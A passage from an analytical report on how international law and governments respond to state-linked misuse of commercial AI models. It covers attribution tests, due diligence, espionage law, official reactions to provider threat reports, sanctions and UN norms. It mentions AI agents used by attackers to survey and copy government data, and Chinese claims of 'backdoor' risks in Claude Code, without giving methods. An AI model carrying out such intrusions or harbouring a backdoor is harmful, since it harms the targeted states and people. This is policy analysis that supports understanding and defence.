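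| The operation linked to UAE officials | Article 8, through instructions from those officials | Proof that they ordered the work as well as receiving it |
| LKM Company, the French advertising agency | Article 8, if a government was the customer | A government client |

In the GTG-1002 case, the operators clearly controlled the agents, but outsiders can't see the link between the operators and Beijing. Anthropic called the group "state-sponsored", but sponsorship isn't a legal category. The United States sponsored the contras, but the International Court of Justice didn't treat their abuses as American acts.

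In the GTG-14010 case, Anthropic was unsure whether the user was a contractor or an officer, and the difference matters greatly in law. If the user was an officer, the work was China's act, even without evidence of an order. A victim would need that evidence if the user was a contractor. Choosing one control test over the other wouldn't help the victim, because the Yugoslav tribunal also required specific instructions for a lone individual. There may never have been an order, since vendors sometimes do work in the hope of selling it.

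The UAE case is the strongest of the four because its file of standing instructions named the officials who would receive the work. If one of them wrote or approved the mission in the file, then the file records an official's instruction, but if the operator wrote it alone, the file shows only whom the operator wanted to please.

LKM Company is the weakest case, since no government client is known. If a Congolese ministry had ordered the agency's articles on the conflict with Rwanda, the state would be responsible even though the agency chose the words and ran the accounts. The Chinese firm in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) has a closer link to a government, because it probably worked for provincial authorities, which are state organs under Article 4. A victim would still have to show that one of them had ordered this campaign rather than other work.

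A court might not accept the companies' findings as they stand. In the Nicaragua case, the judges treated press reports only as support for other evidence. They gave the most weight to officials' statements that went against their own state's interests. A threat report is better informed than most press articles, but a court would probably want to see the logs behind it and question the investigators.

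### Due diligence

A victim that can't prove who ordered an attack might instead accuse a state of failing to stop it. The main authority is the ICJ's Corfu Channel judgment of 1949. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court concluded that no one could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, because Albania kept a close watch on the strait. The court held Albania responsible for not warning the ships.

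The court's general rule was that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. It also let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, because a victim can't easily investigate on another state's territory, a problem that victims of hacking share.

Lawyers call this duty "due diligence." It requires reasonable effort, so a state that makes such an effort but fails to stop an attack hasn't broken it. UN members have endorsed a similar principle for cyberspace as a voluntary norm, but they disagree about whether it is also binding law. Chatham House reports that most states that have published their views say it is binding, as do the European Union and the African Union. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand say it isn't customary law.

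Supporters of a due diligence duty also disagree about whether it covers only attacks a state knew about or also those it should have known about, and whether the state has to prevent attacks or only stop them once it finds out. The Tallinn Manual treats the duty as binding, extends it to what a state should have known, and doesn't require general monitoring. It also limits the duty to operations with serious adverse consequences for another state, which would probably exclude most fake news sites.

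If the duty does bind states, it would ask different things of the states involved in an AI operation:

- **The operator's state** could be expected to investigate and stop the people responsible. A victim of the students in Changsha could give China the evidence and ask it to act. If China ignored a credible warning about serious damage, the victim would have a claim without proving that the students had a government client.
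- **The reseller's state** may have no idea that the business exists. In the Nicaragua case, the court refused to assume that a government knew about small-scale arms smuggling across its territory. A state that received a detailed warning would find it harder to plead ignorance.
- **The provider's state** hosts the computers that run the model, so it might have to ensure that the provider acts on warnings. Providers usually close such accounts anyway.

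A company's knowledge isn't automatically attributed to its government. If Congress required providers to report state-linked users, the reports would give the US government the knowledge that triggers the duty, so a government that wanted to avoid the duty would have a reason not to require them. The United States rejects the rule, so this concern may matter little in Washington, but a state that accepts the rule would have to consider what to do with the reports.

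Due diligence would do little about open-weight models, since no government can make a developer recall the copies.

### Spying may break no rule

Even a victim with perfect evidence might have no claim if the state only copied information. No general treaty bans peacetime espionage, and most states practise it. They also make it a crime at home, so a spy can go to prison for an operation that gave the victim's government no claim against the spy's government. The Tallinn Manual concludes that cyber espionage isn't unlawful in itself, although the way a state carries it out may be.

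The main argument concerns sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. France holds that another state violates its sovereignty by hacking into French systems. Britain says no such specific rule exists for cyber operations that fall short of intervention. On Britain's view, GTG-1002's data thefts would probably break no rule, even if China admitted ordering them. France's view would make them violations of sovereignty, at least when the target was a French system.

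Intervention is a narrower wrong. The ICJ described it as coercion over matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. Reading a ministry's email doesn't coerce anyone. Most covert propaganda doesn't obviously do so either, since it deceives people without forcing a government to act. The UAE-linked testimony for the UN Human Rights Council is hard to call coercive for the same reason, and it is also unclear which state could claim to be injured.

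Chatham House thinks that a large propaganda campaign discouraging people from taking a vaccine during a pandemic could, in certain circumstances, be unlawful intervention. The US military's campaign against the Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines resembles this example. Attributing that campaign to the United States would be easy, since the military is a state organ and a senior official confirmed the campaign, so any dispute would be about whether it broke the law.

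Chatham House found that no state had explicitly tied a public attribution of a cyber operation to a breach of international law. Governments may lack evidence they can show, or they may fear retaliation. Some also prefer to leave the rules vague so they can run such operations themselves.

Embassies have stronger legal protection than ordinary government offices. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes a mission's archives and official correspondence inviolable, and the duty to respect this is clearest for the country that hosts the mission. The Russian-speaking group GTG-20006 targeted embassies, among others. If Russia's foreign intelligence service was behind the group, a state that had files stolen from its embassy in Moscow would have a better claim against Russia than one whose ministry was hacked at home.

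## What do governments do once an operation is exposed?

A government that can't prove another state broke international law, or doesn't want to make that argument, can still publicly accuse the state, charge its hackers with crimes, freeze their money or expel its diplomats. Governments have responded to state-linked hacking in these ways for years. As of early December 2026, however, no government appears to have taken any of these steps based on an AI company's report.

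### Official reactions to GTG-1002

Members of the US Congress responded within three weeks to Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, the group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. On 26 November 2025, two weeks after the report appeared, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The committee attributed the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, but cited only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article about it as evidence. On 2 December, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) raised the report with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and urged continued coordination with Congress and other agencies.

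The letters show that these legislators took Anthropic's findings seriously. The letters aren't political attribution, because a committee or a pair of senators can't speak for the US government. The intelligence agencies were better placed to check who the hackers were, but according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, independent agencies had not yet confirmed Anthropic's attribution.

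The US Director of National Intelligence did not mention GTG-1002 when she presented the agencies' annual threat assessment in March 2026, which was an obvious opportunity to confirm it. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, called China and Russia the most persistent cyber threats and gave one example of hackers using AI, an extortion campaign in August 2025 against governments, health services and religious institutions. She named no company or country in that example, which resembles a criminal case that Anthropic published the same month.

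The agencies' silence is only weak evidence that they doubted Anthropic. The statement had to cover the whole world in a few minutes, and agencies often keep quiet to protect their sources. Criminal charges also take time, as they did after the Sony attack, so prosecutors may still bring a case over GTG-1002.

### Reactions to the September 2026 report

Anthropic's next report linked operations to state bodies or officials in several countries. On the day it came out, Cairncross spoke at a security conference about keeping AI away from adversaries but, in the remarks that appear in CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, did not accuse any government of the operations.

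Vicens and Baptista (2026), in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, called the spying on Ukraine "suspected Russia-linked". The United States and Britain already say that Midnight Blizzard, the group Microsoft blames for the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, works for Russian foreign intelligence. To attribute this campaign to Russia, they would only have to add that the group carried it out.

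US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distillation that week, "likely with Chinese government awareness", KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports. But they did so before Anthropic's report came out, and saying that a government was likely aware of distillation is a weaker claim than saying that it directed it.

Taiwan has said more publicly about an AI-assisted attack than Washington has about GTG-1002. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, Taiwan announced in 2026 that it had suffered a "first-of-a-kind" AI-assisted attack, and suspicion fell on groups linked to China. The Israeli company Dream concluded that AI agents had surveyed government systems, copied data and then moved to the government's IT suppliers. As the victim, Taiwan could examine its own networks instead of relying on an AI provider's records.

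Governments may also have diplomatic reasons to say nothing. The United Arab Emirates is an American partner, and Washington was preparing for talks between President Trump and President Xi when the distillation dispute began. Because Anthropic shares some of its findings privately, officials can use them without publicly endorsing them.

### How China answers

On 14 November 2025 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about GTG-1002. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he did not know the details, called the accusation groundless, and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". His complaint about evidence had some force because, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) points out, Anthropic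 had not disclosed how it identified the hackers.

But Beijing gives much the same answer to accusers who publish more. When US prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals in March 2025, including the i-Soon employees, the same spokesperson called the charges groundless and the United States the world's leading "hacking empire", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals* (2025). In July 2026 the United States and Paraguay reported an intrusion into Paraguayan government systems that they linked to China. Lin accused Washington of smearing China for geopolitical purposes, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026).

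Governments respond similarly to private accusers. Fortune (2023) reported that Beijing dismissed findings by the security company Mandiant as "far-fetched and unprofessional". Denials follow whether an accuser offers a company's word or a detailed indictment, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from them about whether the accusation is true.

China also makes accusations. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, repeats the accusation. Lin had raised it in August 2026, after US authorities seized internet domains that they said Chinese state hackers were using, and complained that Washington had never responded. Each government demands evidence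 from the other without answering the accusations against itself.

Chinese officials have started to include American AI models in these complaints. In July 2026 the authorities warned of "backdoor" risks in older versions of Claude Code, and Anthropic replied that it had never authorised anyone in China to use the product (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, but he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

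ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes a separate public dispute that month between Beijing and Anthropic, in which the foreign ministry responded to the chief executive's call for Washington to restrain China's AI industry.

### The usual measures

Governments have several ways to respond, and each requires a different amount of evidence. The table also shows what an AI provider could contribute.

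| Measure | What it does | Evidence the government needs | What a provider could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint advisory | Security agencies, often from several countries, warn defenders and may name a culprit | As much as the agencies choose to publish | Indicators of compromise and a description of the methods |
| Sanctions | Freeze assets and ban travel or business | A case file that officials can defend if someone challenges it | Names of people and firms to investigate |
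| Criminal charges | Accuse named people and make travel risky for them | Evidence that can support a conviction | Account records and prompts |
| Seizure of domains or servers | Cuts operators off from their equipment | Usually enough to persuade a judge | Addresses that the operators used |
| Expulsion of diplomats | Removes suspected spies and signals displeasure | None in public | Little, unless a diplomat used the account |

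All of these responses are lawful without proof that another state broke international law. A government with such proof could also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts permitted in response to another state's breach. But it would have to meet the legal tests for attribution, which are hard to meet when an operation is deniable.

A court can convict a hacker without deciding which government was behind the operation. International criminal law also applies to individuals. Chatham House reports that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court published a policy in December 2025 to treat war crimes committed by cyber means like any others. Ukraine's security service is preparing evidence for the court about the attack on the phone company Kyivstar, which it blames on hackers from Russian military intelligence.

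Prosecutors would usually need a provider's records as well as its published report. Hakmeh and colleagues describe cross-border requests for evidence as slow and bureaucratic, and say that local law or a company's terms of service can prevent it from handing over data. The European Union's e-Evidence rules, which apply from August 2026, let member states' authorities request certain data directly from service providers, which could speed up some cases if the rules cover AI providers.

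### What the measures did to Russia's proxies

Hakmeh and colleagues examined how well these measures, all of which Western governments used, worked against Russian cyber proxies, mainly between 2022 and 2024. Police from more than ten countries took over the infrastructure of LockBit, a ransomware group, in February 2024. That October, Microsoft and the US Justice Department seized 107 domains from hackers working with Russia's domestic security service. Britain sanctioned 18 Russian military intelligence officers in July 2025, and European countries expelled hundreds of Russian diplomats, though mostly not over specific cyberattacks.

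The police operation against LockBit had the clearest effect. The group reopened its website within days, but the police had exposed its internal data and criminals no longer trusted it. Its activity fell sharply and has not really recovered. Police also sent warnings to volunteers in NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic, and the authorities believe that some of the less committed volunteers stopped. The United States had a suspected member extradited from a third country and announced charges against her in December 2025. She has pleaded not guilty.

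Other groups replaced those that the police disrupted, and attacks on NATO countries continued. Hakmeh and colleagues found "no publicly available evidence" that the accumulated pressure had changed Russia's strategic reliance on proxies. This doesn't prove that deterrence failed, because a decision in Moscow against an operation would probably not become public. Russia was also fighting a large war and was already under far heavier sanctions. A government with more to lose might respond differently.

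The European Union's difficulties are partly institutional. Since 2017 it has had a "Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox", a set of responses that escalates from joint statements to sanctions. But sanctions need the agreement of every member state, and the EU has imposed few. Hakmeh and colleagues propose a permanent sanctions team, with members from at least the United States, Britain, the EU, Australia, Canada and Japan, that would prepare cases against known proxy networks in advance.

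They also recommend acting against the businesses that keep proxies running, such as hosting companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. In November 2025, Canada for the first time sanctioned suppliers of digital infrastructure for Russia's campaigns. Access resellers would be an obvious target for a similar policy. Like LockBit, they depend on their customers' trust, and some secretly save those customers' conversations. Governments could do a reseller considerable harm by publishing proof of that, even if no court could reach its owners.

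### What states have promised at the United Nations

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace. It also wrote in its report that states "must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts" through computer systems, and should try to stop others from using their territory to do so. A second group repeated this in 2021.

The rule on proxies covers only acts that are already unlawful, so it may not apply to most spying and covert propaganda.

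Both groups also agreed that accusations against states should be "substantiated", and that tracing an attack to a country's territory or computers may not be enough to blame its government. They did not decide how much evidence is enough or who should judge it. Beijing's complaints about missing evidence therefore have a basis in texts that Western governments also accepted. The groups were writing for states, not companies, so Anthropic could choose how much evidence to publish about GTG-1002. A government that repeated the accusation would face more pressure to prove it, which may be another reason no government has repeated it.

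The Security Council could in theory judge such disputes, but its permanent members include China, Russia and the United States. In 2022 the United States proposed stronger sanctions on North Korea and gave a detailed account of hacking by the Lazarus Group, based on a UN panel's findings. China and Russia vetoed the draft resolution.

A UN working group open to all member states ended in July 2025 by agreeing to set up a permanent forum, the UN Global Mechanism, which began work in March 2026. Hakmeh and colleagues expect it to focus on helping states build up their defences. They expect little progress on proxies because the disagreements that held back the working group remain. They also see no American leadership to match Russia's influence in the meetings.

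### Do other agreements cover AI services?

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the spread and irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. It is voluntary and mainly concerns companies that sell spyware, software flaws or hacking services. Some of the firms in Anthropic's reports, such as surveillance vendors, resemble those sellers. General-purpose model providers don't, because they forbid the use the process is meant to restrain. An agreement that required governments to check a hacking company's customers could be a model for checks on AI customers, but governments would have to extend it.

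In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain hopes to negotiate it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes China and Russia. The compact is the only one of these initiatives about AI itself, but its main concern is people losing control of AI. It would help expose state-linked users only if "incidents" came to include a customer's misuse of a model that works as intended.

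| Initiative | Main subject | Does it cover covert state use of commercial models? |
|---|---|---|
| UN norms of 2015 and 2021 | State behaviour in cyberspace | Only if the operation itself is unlawful |
| UN Global Mechanism | Continuing talks on cybersecurity | Could discuss it, but sets no rule of its own |
| Pall Mall Process | Commercial hacking tools and services | Not general-purpose models, at least as yet |
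| Manchester Compact | Human control and safety of AI | Possibly, through the disclosure of incidents |

### Using private firms against unproven proxies

In 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum that changes what can happen to a hacking group when no link to a state is found. According to Just Security, the memo creates a programme that lets approved private companies spy on and attack foreign criminal groups under federal control and oversight. The groups must have committed cyber-enabled crime against Americans or American interests, and they cannot be part of a foreign government or "wholly operated under a foreign government's direction".

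Unless the intelligence agencies provide clear intelligence that a group is connected to a foreign government, officials must assume that it isn't, and the companies may go after it.

A lack of evidence linking a proxy to its state sponsor normally protects both, but under the memo it protects only the sponsor. Suppose a foreign security service pays a criminal gang through intermediaries, and American agencies can't trace the money. Washington would have no case against the service, but an American company could get permission to break into the gang's servers. The service could keep the company out by claiming the gang as its own, but it would then lose its deniability.

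The definition may also cover groups with known state ties. i-Soon, the Shanghai contractor, allegedly hacked some targets for Chinese agencies and others on its own initiative, so a lawyer could argue that no government "wholly" operated it. But the agencies applying the definition have to show a connection, which seems much easier to prove. Officials were still preparing detailed guidance when Just Security published its analysis, and that guidance may settle which test applies.

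The arrangement also gives Washington some deniability of its own. It can damage a rival's proxy while calling the target a criminal gang, so neither government has to acknowledge a clash. That could keep a dispute quiet, as when Washington and Moscow played down the Russian deaths in Syria in 2018. But the dispute could escalate if the sponsor values the gang and treats the intrusion as an American attack, which it might legally be because the federal government controls the programme. The memo prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force, but Just Security warns that operations are hard to keep within those limits.

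The memo does not exclude AI agents. According to Just Security, the administration is probably open to using them. It recommends limits that include realistic testing, a way to shut the agents down and tamper-proof logs. The logs would help officials investigate a mistake, but if they leaked, they would also show who had ordered the operation.

### Buying the models openly

Governments also use commercial models under contract. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, to make their technology available on classified systems. According to Just Security, press reports in June suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive cyber operations.

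A government with a contract for an AI model doesn't have to deceive the provider, but it can still hide an operation from the target and the public. For example, a Pentagon announcement that it has bought access to a model doesn't reveal which networks an agency later uses the model to enter. Publicly known arms manufacturers supplied covert operations in the same way long before AI.

These contracts make it harder to agree on a norm against covert use. If the reports about the NSA are right, Washington is unlikely to promise not to use commercial models for deniable hacking. It could more easily promise not to obtain access through false identities, stolen keys or unauthorised resellers, because American agencies can sign contracts with the leading providers. China would have good reason to call that promise one-sided, since American companies refuse to serve its government. It already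 accuses Washington of "double standards" over distillation.

A narrower agreement might be more realistic. States could promise not to impersonate real organisations at the UN, for example, or not to use any AI model to attack hospitals. Such rules would concern what an operation does, so they would apply equally whether a government had a contract with the provider, used a reseller or ran an open-weight model on its own machines. They would still depend on somebody identifying the state responsible.

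The contracts also affect how foreign governments will respond to the providers' reports. A company that supplies American intelligence agencies and exposes their rivals' operations has a conflict of interest, even if every finding is accurate. It is unlikely to publish a similar report on its own government's classified work. Beijing has not yet used this argument against the GTG-1002 findings, but the Chinese warnings about Claude Code and Mythos suggest it already regards American models as potential tools of the American state.
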